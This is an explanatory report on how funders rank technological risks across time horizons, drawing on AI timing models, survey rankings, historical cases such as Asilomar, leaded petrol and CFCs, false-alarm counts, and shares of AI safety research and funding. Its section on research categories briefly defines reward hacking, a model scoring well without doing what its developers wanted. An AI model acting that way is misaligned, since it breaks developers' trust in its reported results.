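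Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned this into two simple models. "Soon" means that human-level AI arrives within 20 years, so by 2035, and "later" means in the 50 years after that. The first model compares the direct value of an extra unit of work aimed at each case by multiplying three ratios:

(probability of soon ÷ probability of later) × (usefulness of today's work for soon ÷ usefulness for later) × (total resources for later ÷ total resources for soon)

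The last ratio is inverted because Cotton-Barratt, like 80,000 Hours, assumes logarithmic returns. If the later problem will receive ten times as much work in total, an extra unit of work adds a tenth as much to the chance of solving it.

He asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, work for the soon case was about three times as valuable, even though that case was less than a quarter as likely.

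The second model assumes that work attracts more work and that both fields keep growing exponentially. The comparison then depends on how much work people have already done on each problem. The median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much, so the ratio is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. This makes work on the later problem about one and a half times as valuable as work on the nearer one. Cotton-Barratt designed the models to err in opposite directions and thought the truth was probably in between.

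Each input comes from only five to eight people, so the medians make the inputs look much more certain than they are. Multiplying the lowest estimates in the first model gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. Perhaps no one person held all the lowest or all the highest views, but Cotton-Barratt accepts that switching from one person's estimates to another's might reverse the result. The models are better evidence that funders shouldn't ignore the early case than that they should prefer it.

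They also don't support a general preference for nearer harms. Cotton-Barratt favours earlier risks, other things being equal, because people will have had less time to work on them. This reasoning applies to AI that arrives sooner than most people expect, but not to payment fraud, which banks have been working on for decades.

Cotton-Barratt also noticed a reason people might avoid the early case even if it is the better bet. If there is a 1 per cent chance that AI comes soon, researchers who prepare for it have a 99 per cent chance of looking as though they wasted their careers. A funder should judge them by the odds when they started, but a hiring committee or a newspaper may not.

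Later research looked at how fast to spend money on the same problem. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a tool that calculates a spending schedule for safety work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental tasks as well as people. It tentatively concludes that funders should together spend at least 5 per cent of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35 per cent. The higher figures depend partly on how soon a funder expects AGI, because saved money can grow but is worth little if AGI arrives before anyone spends it.

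Funders can also support a mix of projects for different periods, which *Timing of existential risk mitigation* recommends because the same risk can cause harm in different ways at different times. If climate change did enormous damage within ten years, for example, the cause would more likely be unforeseen feedback effects than the slow build-up of industrial emissions. For alignment, a funder might pay to monitor today's AI agents and to train people for problems that aren't clear yet.

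### Thirtieth in two years, fifth in ten

The choice of time horizon can change a ranking as much as the choice of criterion. For the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), people from business, government, universities and elsewhere estimated the severity of 33 risks over two and ten years.

| Risk | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Geoeconomic confrontation (such as sanctions and trade restrictions) | 1st | 19th |
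| Misinformation and disinformation | 2nd | 4th |
| Extreme weather | 4th | 1st |
| Cyber insecurity | 6th | 8th |
| Biodiversity loss and ecosystem collapse | 26th | 2nd |
| Adverse outcomes of AI | 30th | 5th |

The World Economic Forum notes that AI climbs more places than any other risk between the two-year and ten-year rankings in its survey. A government using the survey would put AI near the bottom of its list if it were preparing for the next two years, but near the top if it were preparing for the next ten.

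The World Economic Forum suggests two explanations for the low rank. Respondents may think harm from AI is still relatively distant, or they may count it under other risks, such as war or disinformation. If they count it under other risks, the two-year list understates their worry about AI, because some of it is included in disinformation, which ranks second.

The report also gives a third ranking, based on which single risk respondents thought most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026. AI came eighth, with 4 per cent of the choices, though it was rated almost the least severe risk over two years. This difference probably comes from the type of question rather than an expected fall in the danger from AI. A small group of very worried people can raise a risk's rank when everyone names only one, but they have much less effect on an average rating.

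The ten-year list is a better guide for research with a long lead time. Suppose the respondents are right and serious harm from AI arrives around 2036. A funder who reads only two-year lists may not see AI near the top until about 2034, leaving two years to do the research.

The 2023 edition of the UK's National Risk Register placed sudden emergencies on a grid of likelihood and impact, but treated AI as a chronic risk, one that does its damage gradually. This avoided the need to estimate when AI would cause harm, but it also meant ministers couldn't use the grid to compare AI with a pandemic or a flood.

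### How an earlier judgement turned out

In 2016 the study panel of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind, and thought nobody was likely to develop machines with long-term goals and intentions of their own in the near future. Many experts would have agreed about the pace. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) cites a survey estimate of a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by about 2066.

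Ten years later, AI does a good deal of AI research. OpenAI published a first account of how AI speeds up its own research in September 2026 and a second, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, on 18 November. The second estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing code for running models for users.

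These results don't prove the panel wrong about imminence. AI had not endangered humankind by 2026, and an agent that completes an afternoon's research task doesn't necessarily have its own goals. But the panel's reassurance would have been a poor guide to research planning, because work on a threat can be due long before the threat is imminent. If people need a reliable way to oversee AI systems that do research by 2030, and developing one takes 14 years, the work had to start by 2016.

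Nordmann's judgement has held up less well. In 2007 he said human-level AI within 50 years was not credible and thought ethicists shouldn't spend their time on it. Three decades of those 50 years remain, and probably few governments share his confidence. But he was criticising several predictions at once, including immortality, which people are still not close to achieving. Human-level AI has come closer, which is a reason to check each forecast on its merits, but it doesn't make the other forecasts more credible.

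Companies could also delay the harm by slowing AI development. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that in September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. In *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI treats a slowdown as a decision the whole field may face as it gets closer to systems that can improve themselves. If harm arrives two years later, the latest useful start for research is also two years later. But a slowdown doesn't shorten the lead time that research needs, so it helps alignment only if researchers use the extra years.

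### Small harms that add up

The choice between near and distant harms would matter less if near harms could lead to distant ones, as Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. Most writing on existential risk from AI describes a "decisive" catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system causes extinction or permanent ruin in one abrupt event. She adds an "accumulative" kind, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

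| | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems, each doing limited damage |
| Spread | Quickly, through almost everything | Through particular parts of the economy, politics and the military |
| Course | Fast, with nothing to correct it | Gradual weakening, then collapse after a trigger |

She compares AI harms to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total can change the climate irreversibly. Emissions add up in the same atmosphere, but AI harms would have to make one another worse to have a similar effect, as when surveillance leads to protests, protests lead to more surveillance, and people stop trusting their government.

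Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, deepfakes have made public debate almost impossible, and criminals can break into household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Financial markets crash, riots follow, and people distrust one another too much to organise a common response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

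The scenario makes the idea easy to picture, but it doesn't show that small harms are enough. Its trigger is an attack on three continents' power grids, which would count as a catastrophe under almost any of the schemes, even in a healthy society. A shock that would overwhelm a weakened society but not a healthy one would test her argument better.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that today's world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble in one place can spread everywhere, but weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, because most of the disrupted economies and supply chains recovered.

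Another objection is that nobody can track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh thinks the complexity is realistic and calls for simulations and for monitoring early warning signs. That is a reasonable research programme, but until it produces results, a funder can't estimate the probability of the accumulative path with any confidence, and can't do so for the decisive path either.

The argument still reveals a gap in how people rank risks, because a panel that rates disinformation, job loss and cyberattacks one at a time can rate each correctly and miss what they would do together. The usual definitions of existential catastrophe contribute to this gap. Kasirzadeh quotes Ord's view that such a catastrophe must be a single decisive event, and that definition excludes accumulated harms before anyone estimates their risk.

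She says that not all social risks have existential implications. Fraud that a bank refunds, for example, does little lasting damage to society. But disinformation that stops people believing election results, or attacks that make power grids unreliable, could make the next crisis harder to survive. A funder could therefore rate near-term harms as more severe the more they weaken society's ability to recover.

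Kasirzadeh wants researchers to study how social harms could build up into existential threats as much as they study how a superintelligent system might fail. The two problems need different work. She proposes that international bodies oversee advanced AI development, much as they try to limit nuclear weapons, while a network of regulators watches particular sectors and shares data on how harms combine. A funder who pays only for alignment research will have little to offer those regulators. Funding only separate studies of fraud, bias and job loss may not help them much more, since somebody also has to study how these harms interact.

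## Which technologies were misranked, and which criteria were at fault?

A funder misranks a risk by placing it clearly higher or lower than the evidence at the time justified, regardless of what happened later. Suppose a panel gives each of ten possible disasters a 10 per cent chance and funds research on all of them. Even if every estimate is right, about nine of the disasters will never happen, and those will look like false alarms.

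People who know how a decision turned out find it hard to judge it by this standard. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had groups of people read about a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and gave each group a different ending. Each group tended to think its own ending had been likely, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias. The best protection is to go back to what people knew, asked and ignored when they made the decision.

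*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by Hansen and Tickner, describes the American swine flu programme of 1976. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey had caught a new strain similar to the flu of 1918, and one died. New strains had always led to major epidemics before, and those of 1957 and 1968 had killed about 70,000 and 33,000 people. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. Officials suspended the programme after about 40 million people had received the vaccine, because of reports of a rare neurological disease among recipients, and the flu never came back.

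Officials were right to rank the flu high in March 1976. If they made a mistake, it was committing to vaccinate everybody. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic, but the advisory committee never properly discussed this. Officials also knew of a British test in which the virus gave only minor symptoms to four of six volunteers. Hansen and Tickner count the programme as a false alarm, but think it is still far from obvious that the decision was wrong.

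A risk can also look overrated because people dealt with it. Many old computer programs stored years as two digits, so they might have read 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent years on repairs, and the failures on 1 January 2000 were mostly minor. The repairs may have worked, or the danger may have been exaggerated. Some countries that had done much less also had few serious failures, which suggests that part of the spending was unnecessary. But many of those countries relied less on old computers, and some of their software came from suppliers who had already fixed it. Programmers did find real faults, but that doesn't show how much should have been spent on fixing them.

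### Asilomar and the appeal of the new

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put genes from a monkey virus into bacteria. The virus caused tumours in hamsters, and the bacterium, *E. coli*, lives in the human gut. The microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Berg consulted his colleagues and dropped that part of the work. Two years later, new methods made it easy to join DNA from any two organisms, and a committee under Berg called for a pause in some of these "recombinant DNA" experiments. Scientists everywhere observed the pause. In February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume under strict safety guidelines.

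Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, write that people feared a harmless microbe might acquire genes that made it resistant to antibiotics, able to produce a toxin, or capable of causing cancer. These fears came from using novelty as a criterion for risk. *Trust in Science* quotes the committee's warning about "novel types of infectious DNA elements" whose properties nobody could fully predict. Berg and Singer, who both helped to organise the conference, later complained that the public debate had focused mainly on the techniques' novelty. One result was that crops with a few known genetic changes faced stricter rules than conventionally bred crops with many unknown ones.

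The scientists had hoped to calm the public, but according to Time's *Doomsday* they alarmed it instead, with scare headlines and a Senate hearing within two months. Fredrickson describes half a decade of hearings, draft laws and attempts to ban the research through the courts. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some experiments at Harvard and MIT for six months.

The feared epidemics never came. By 1995 scientists had done millions of experiments, and Berg and Singer knew of no documented hazard to public health. Biologists had also learned that DNA often moves between species in nature, so combining DNA from different species was less unnatural than it had seemed. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, call the fears "greatly overstated" but still consider the conference a success.

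*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) distinguishes a real problem from a real risk, and whether recombinant DNA was misranked depends on that distinction. The problem turned out not to exist, but the risk could still have been real in 1975, meaning that a sensible person with the information of the time would have worried. Many who wanted caution never thought disaster more likely than not. Grace found no strong argument for safety that they clearly should have seen, and tentatively sides with the majority, who thought the concern worth acting on. The majority's view is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the scientists also wanted to write their own rules before Congress did. Some people also had good reasons to doubt the danger, including that mutant organisms in laboratories were usually feeble.

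Caution also had fairly small drawbacks. James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure and a fierce critic of the guidelines, recalled losing a couple of years. The authorities relaxed the rules as evidence came in. Laboratory safety, which had been poor, also improved. Fredrickson describes researchers handling viruses on open benches and moving cultures by sucking them into glass tubes. According to Distillations, when an interviewer asked Berg in 1977 whether he regretted raising the alarm, he said that "in that time and place it was the right thing to do".

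The ranking looks worse when compared with the dangers that got less attention. Grace reports that laboratories in 1975 had hardly dealt with hazards from natural organisms, some already known to be deadly. David Baltimore, another of the organisers, told her that worry about engineered bioweapons had probably distracted people from natural ones, which he still thought were the better choice for anyone building a weapon. Recombinant DNA deserved study in 1974, but it is much less clear that it deserved more study than the tumour viruses some of the same people were already working with.

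The organisers also left biological warfare and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda. Berg and Singer explain that time was short and that the ethical questions were too speculative and "certainly not imminent". Excluding topics because they were not imminent was reasonable for a meeting of a few days, but nobody had arranged another meeting to discuss them.

### Grey goo and genetic tests

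The severity criterion led people to rank nanotechnology too high, as novelty had with recombinant DNA. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described machines the size of large molecules that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. If one escaped and fed on living matter, its copies might consume the biosphere and leave what became known as "grey goo". Nobody has built such a machine, but the computer scientist Bill Joy brought the idea to a wide audience in Wired magazine in 2000, and in 2003 British newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about it.

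Runaway self-copying nanomachines would be as bad an outcome as any, so a panel that rated severity alone would have had to rank them first. But the evidence that they could happen was poor even then. The chemist Richard Smalley objected in 2001 that a machine's own atoms would get in the way of the atoms it was trying to place. Drexler disagreed, but in 2004 he and a colleague explained that a molecular factory would not need to copy itself in the wild, so someone would have to build a runaway machine deliberately. That made the feared accident much less plausible. The same year, Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering concentrated on nanoparticles, which were already in some sunscreens and whose effects on the lungs nobody had studied properly.

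How badly grey goo was misranked depends on whose attention one counts. It took up a lot of space in newspapers and novels, and Nordmann thought such futures took too much of ethicists' time. But it probably diverted little laboratory money from nanoparticle research. A few people had good reason to work out whether self-replicating machines were possible, and a funder should hope that a small exploratory budget produces results like Drexler's second thoughts.

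Genetic discrimination was a more ordinary fear. A test might reveal that a healthy woman was likely to develop cancer, and an insurer or employer might then reject her. By 1995 Berg and Singer thought people would need protection from this. Novelty raised its ranking, because the tests seemed different from other medical information. ELSI's fixed share of the genome budget then ensured that someone would study it. Congress argued over bills for more than a decade before it passed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act in 2008. The law covers health insurance and employment but leaves out life insurance.

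Well-documented cases were rare before the law. In one of the clearest, an American railway company secretly ran genetic tests on workers who had reported wrist injuries, and stopped when the government sued it in 2001. Few lawsuits under the law have reached a jury. One of the best known involved a use of DNA testing that no ethics panel had foreseen, in which a warehouse company compared its workers' DNA to find out who was leaving faeces in the building.

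The small number of cases is weak evidence that the fear was exaggerated. Many states had their own laws before 2008, few people had taken tests that an insurer could use, and applicants don't always learn why a company rejected them. The fear was also harmful because it put some people off useful tests and medical research. These were good reasons to study the problem.

They don't rebut the critics who thought genetic information needed no laws of its own. From 2008, federal law protected Americans who had a gene linked to disease but no symptoms. In much of the country, though, insurers selling individual policies could still turn away someone who already had diabetes, until broader rules took effect in 2014.

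### Harms that nobody was counting

In 1921 engineers at General Motors discovered that a lead compound stopped car engines from knocking. Three years later, several workers who made it died of lead poisoning. The US Surgeon General held a conference in 1925, where the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned about lead from exhaust fumes building up in city streets. An official committee then examined drivers and garage workers, found no clear cases of poisoning, and saw no good grounds for a ban. It asked for more research, and the industry paid for most of it over the next four decades. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol only in the 1970s.

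This was a misranking on the evidence of the time. Doctors had known for centuries that lead is poisonous, and engineers knew of other ways to prevent knocking. The committee's mistake was to look for sick individuals. Suppose lead lowers the IQ of 50 million children by two points each (an invented figure). No doctor could attribute any one child's loss to petrol. But if IQ is normally distributed with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the share of children who score below 70 rises from 2.3 to 3.1 per cent, or about 400,000 more children with serious learning difficulties. The pervasiveness criterion would have raised the risk's ranking if anyone had multiplied the small loss per person by the number of people breathing the fumes.

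Asbestos diseases can take decades to appear, so the number of people falling ill at any time reflected working conditions a generation earlier. British factory inspectors noticed the damage before 1900, but Britain didn't ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. A panel ranking risks by imminence should have counted from when workers started inhaling the dust. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* partly blames such delays on scientists who demand very strong evidence before accepting that a substance causes harm. That standard is reasonable for publishing a finding, but a funder choosing what to investigate needs much less evidence.

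Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are a fairer test of what people could have known. Manufacturers adopted them around 1930 because, unlike earlier refrigerants, they were neither toxic nor flammable. The scientist James Lovelock measured them in the air over the Atlantic and wrote in 1973 that they posed no conceivable hazard. The next year, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would last long enough to drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight would break them up and release chlorine that destroys ozone.

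Before 1974, CFCs were neglected more through bad luck than bad judgement, since nobody had described how they could do harm. The neglect is much harder to excuse after that. The United States and a few other countries banned most CFC spray cans within several years, but other uses grew, and governments agreed on international limits only in 1987, two years after British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. The stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen also meant that the damage would continue for decades after people stopped using them. Irreversibility was therefore the criterion that mattered most, as EPA's ecologists saw in 1987.

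CHE (2013), a set of slides on the costs of inaction, credits the action taken on ozone depletion from 1987 with avoiding 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. That success has made the problem look overrated to some people, much like the year 2000 bug. Ozone depletion is one of the supposed false alarms that Hansen and Tickner collected from critics of regulation.

Social media is the least certain of these cases. When Facebook opened to the general public in 2006, parents worried mainly about privacy and strangers contacting their children. A website for keeping up with friends seemed familiar, and few people studied what it might do to teenagers' mental health. If social media does harm them, the harm is spread over a huge number of users, and the companies held most of the data needed to measure it. But researchers still disagree about how much of the rise in teenage anxiety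 and depression social media explains, so it isn't clear that the risk was underrated.

The evidence from Myanmar is firmer. By 2014, local groups and foreign researchers were warning Facebook that people were using it to stir up violence against Muslims. In 2018, after the army had driven hundreds of thousands of Rohingya out of the country, United Nations investigators called Facebook a useful instrument for spreading hate, and the company admitted it had not done enough. Facebook had employed very few people who could read Burmese. The warnings were specific and came from people who could see the harm, but those people were far from the staff who set the company's priorities.

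### How many alarms turn out to be false?

The best-known collection of underrated risks is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, whose first volume was published in 2001. Its 14 case studies, listed by Agriculture XPRT, include asbestos, CFCs and related chemicals, and mad cow disease. The agency calls all 14 false negatives, meaning that someone gave an early warning and nobody acted on it. The editors had invited industry to suggest false positives, cases in which governments acted on a danger that didn't exist, but received no suitable examples. Hansen and Tickner then looked for false positives for the second volume, published in 2013.

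Hansen and Tickner searched for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", followed up references, and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 alleged false alarms, most of which came from a few authors. They counted a false alarm as real only if a government had regulated the activity because it suspected a risk, and later evidence showed with at least 67 per cent confidence that the risk was absent. For this evidence, they relied on international expert reviews where these existed, then on national ones, and otherwise on journal articles.

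| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Asbestos in schools |
| Still undecided | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Action against one risk could raise another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Real false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The four cases were swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize blight. The United States required a warning label on saccharin in 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but scientists later found that it does so through a mechanism that appears irrelevant to humans. American regulators held back food irradiation for years although it was safe for consumers. The US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize in 1971 in case the blight returned, but it came back in a much milder form.

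Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced, since 4 of the 88 cases, or under 5 per cent, were real false alarms. But that figure depends heavily on the 32 undecided cases. Among only the real risks and real false alarms, the share is 4 out of 32, or 12.5 per cent. If every undecided case proved harmless, it would be 36 out of 88, or 41 per cent.

The first condition, government restriction, is also the wrong one for research triage. No government restricted the MMR vaccine, so the review doesn't count the claim that it causes autism as a false alarm. Yet researchers had to run several large studies to show there was no link. Those studies were worth doing, because frightened parents were refusing a vaccine that protects children from measles. But they still used research attention on a danger that did not exist, and a funder would want to count that.

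In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) attacked an earlier version of the review for labelling highly uncertain risks as real. In some of his examples, the review took a regulator's deliberately cautious assumption as fact or treated a statistical association as proof of cause. He thinks this could explain why the review found so few false alarms. The published list gives his objection some support, since it puts the flavouring monosodium glutamate in the same category as asbestos. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort some cases differently, and they published the whole list so that others could try.

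A second count produced a very different result. The sociologist Allan Mazur reviewed 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that an earlier researcher had collected. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, he judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 (42 per cent) mistaken. He counted warnings whether or not a government had acted on them, and he had no large group of undecided cases. His figure is therefore closer to what a research funder needs, though 31 controversies from one period is a small sample.

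Mazur also looked for early signs that could have distinguished true warnings from false ones. Warnings were more often valid when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from officials or campaigners. Rachel Carson is an important exception, because she warned about the pesticide DDT as a writer outside any research institution. The amount of press coverage was unrelated to whether a warning was valid. This counts against schemes such as SHERPA's, which give an issue a higher score if it is likely to be publicly debated, at least if the score is meant to reflect danger.

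The way cases were selected limits what all of these counts can show. Hansen and Tickner took their cases from people who were looking for excessive regulation, so their list should contain more false alarms than a typical set of regulated risks. But critics write about famous cases, and a needless rule on an obscure chemical may never have reached the list. The 14 cases from 2001 have the opposite bias, because the agency was looking for warnings that people had ignored. When Hansen and Tickner say that false positives are rare compared with false negatives, they are comparing collections that different people assembled for different purposes, and neither collection shows how many risks officials had considered.

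Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) show a better way to choose cases in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*. They were studying whether Europe or America regulates more cautiously, and they considered cases chosen for prominence "an invitation to bias and error". So they pooled hundreds of published lists of risks, including EPA's *Unfinished Business*, merged the duplicates into 2,878 separate risks, and drew 100 at random. They found no significant difference in average caution between the two sides from 1970 to 2004, whereas earlier writers had used selected cases to argue that one side or the other was more cautious. The same method could measure misranking, but assembling and scoring their sample took about two years. It would also miss any risk that was not on a list, such as CFCs before 1974.

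### Which criteria failed, and how

Every criterion in the next table did some good in other cases. The last column gives a question that might have prevented the mistake if someone had asked it.

| Criterion | Where it misled people | A question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Recombinant DNA drew attention away from natural organisms; genetic information got protection before other health information | Does something older already do the same harm? |
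| Severity | Grey goo | Has anyone shown a way for it to happen? |
| Probability | CFCs after 1974, when governments waited for stronger proof | How much proof is enough to justify research, as opposed to a ban? |
| Imminence | Asbestos; the topics that Asilomar excluded | When does exposure begin, and who will look at the later harms? |
| Pervasiveness | Leaded petrol, because nobody added up the small losses | What is the loss per person times the number of people? |
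| Irreversibility | CFCs, because safety tests covered only poison and fire | How long would the damage last if people stopped tomorrow? |
| Tractability | Swine flu, where a vaccine was available and seemed safe | Can we prepare now and decide later? |
| Measurability | Social media, because companies held the data | Who could measure this, and what would it take? |

The table omits neglectedness because it can't be judged from these cases alone. Independent researchers badly neglected lead in petrol for forty years, and more work on it would have done a great deal of good. Few people studied grey goo either, but a larger field would probably have achieved little. The two cases differed in the evidence of danger, which neglectedness doesn't measure.

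Among the criteria that led people to rank risks too high, novelty has the worst record, but that record is based on two cases, and the concern was partly justified in both. The risks that people ranked too low have more in common, since lead, asbestos and CFCs all did their damage slowly and to people who could not easily trace it to a cause. Ranking risks by how visible, measurable and recent their harm is will tend to miss such risks. Among AI's near-term harms, small biases in widely used software fit this description well. Alignment fits it only partly, because its supporters worry about a harm that hasn't happened, while people were already breathing lead when the committee met in 1925.

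Grace wrote her study to find out how closely Asilomar resembles work on AI risk. Both involved a new and complicated danger, arguments that drew on several fields, and few chances to learn from mistakes. But Asilomar dealt with experiments scientists could already do, whereas work on AI risk in 2015 was mostly preparation for something at least fifteen years away. The fears at Asilomar did not come true, but because they concerned a near-term danger, they are poor evidence about whether people overrate distant ones. Grace also noted that prominent biologists led the Asilomar effort, while AI researchers seldom led the work on AI risk. That difference has since shrunk, as Bengio's role in the International AI Safety Report shows.

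We can't estimate an error rate for AI from these cases. People remember Asilomar and leaded petrol because someone thought the priorities were wrong, and few people write histories of risks that funders ranked about right. Adding ETICA's joint fourth place for AI, or TechEthos's decision to leave AI out, wouldn't help, because those cases were picked for the same reason.

Even an unbiased handful of cases would provide little evidence about rare disasters. Suppose one panel gives each of ten unrelated risks a 5 per cent chance, another gives each 0.1 per cent, and none of them happens. The probability of that result is about 60 per cent on the first panel's estimates and 99 per cent on the second's, so it favours the second panel only slightly. With 100 unrelated risks, the figures would be 0.6 and 90 per cent, which would decisively favour the second panel. AI risks are fewer than that,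 and they are related, since many depend on how fast the same models improve. For human extinction, the record can only ever contain false alarms, because nobody would survive to record a correct warning.

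## Do rankings change what researchers study?

A funder can rank risks sensibly and still achieve little if researchers keep studying the same problems. Published papers are the easiest place to look for an effect, although they leave out the safety work that companies keep private.

### What companies and universities publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). Strauss and colleagues used keywords and a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, then used a model to sort them into eight categories. A paper with authors from several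 institutions counted only partly towards each.

Safety and reliability made up 16 per cent of the companies' papers and 12 per cent of the universities'. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, mostly before release, and did less work on bias. Strauss and colleagues write that only universities still pay attention to bias, but their chart leaves out any category in which an institution had fewer than ten papers, so the companies may still publish a little on it.

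Strauss and colleagues also searched the whole collection for topics that matter once the public is using a model, including misinformation, medicine, finance, persuasion and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Only 4 per cent of all company papers on generative AI and 6 per cent of university ones matched, and none of the matching papers dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. Many of the matching papers are not about safety, including about three quarters of those on medicine, so the 4 per cent is not comparable with alignment's share of safety papers.

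The categories also affect the results. Strauss and colleagues define alignment to include making AI systems functional and helpful, so a paper on getting better answers from a chatbot can count as alignment even if the researchers never thought about loss of control. Reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted, counts as alignment in the eight categories but as a behavioural risk in the keyword search.

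### How much AI research is about safety?

The newest count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026), used a language model to read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences had accepted since 2019. The share about AI safety rose from 0.3 per cent in 2019 to 1.5 per cent in 2023 and 8.3 per cent in 2026. The 2026 figure covers only two of the conferences, but all three have had similar shares.

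The share is 4.2 per cent over the whole period. It falls quickly under narrower definitions, according to this recalculation from the published topic counts.

| What counts as safety | Papers | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 safety topics | 2,328 | 4.2% |
| All except interpretability (explaining a model's inner workings) | 1,671 | 3.0% |
| Also without red-teaming and adversarial robustness (attacking models, and making them resist attack) | 1,087 | 1.9% |
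| Only alignment training, oversight of very capable systems, deception and control | 664 | 1.2% |

None of these figures includes papers on bias, which went into a separate class for ethics and fairness.

Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* uses a much broader count. It lists 11,829 articles with an American author from 2019 to 2024, or 21 per cent of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. The conference count has 585 for the same six years. Part of the gap comes from including journals and smaller conferences, and part must come from the definition of safety. People can therefore choose the count that supports their view on whether safety is neglected.

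### Two groups that seldom write together

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied whether AI safety researchers collaborate with researchers in AI ethics, the field that covers most present harms. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and kept 6,442 after a language model checked the matches. The two fields were almost equal in size, with 2,874 papers containing only safety keywords, 2,959 containing only ethics keywords and 609 containing both.

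The choice of conferences favoured ethics research. Two of the twelve conferences specialise in the ethics and fairness of AI, and they supplied 1,473 papers to the initial pool, while the one that specialises in secure and trustworthy machine learning supplied 130.

Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between people in the same group. Safety and ethics researchers were also harder to link through shared co-authors. Five steps connected 16.9 per cent of such pairs, compared with 21.5 per cent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random. The divide is real, but it is less complete than one might conclude from the 83.1 per cent figure, because about half of these authors had a mixed record.

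Roytburg and Miller warn that contact between safety and ethics researchers depends on very few people, since 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the two groups. With the safety and ethics labels shuffled, the figure was still 53 per cent, so most of that concentration comes from how scientists generally collaborate.

Funders with different criteria could have caused the division between the two fields. But the same pattern would appear if computer scientists and social scientists preferred to write with people who share their training.

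### Three funders and their reasons

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) and the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* give very different reasons for funding work on AI. The table also includes the UK's Alignment Project, with the first-round total reported by Griffin.

| Funder | Stated aim | Money | Topics |
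|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Progress on the "most important and neglected problems" | $351 million in 2025; on track for over $1 billion in 2026 | Technical AI safety, security, and training and recruiting people for the field |
| Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations | Giving people a say in the future of AI | $500 million over five years | Democracy, education, culture, work, security |
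| Alignment Project | Stopping AI systems from endangering collective security | £27 million for 60 projects | Alignment and control |

Coefficient Giving expects to commit about ten times as much in 2026 as Humanity AI plans to spend in an average year. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Other AI safety donors are growing too. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that Longview directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 total.

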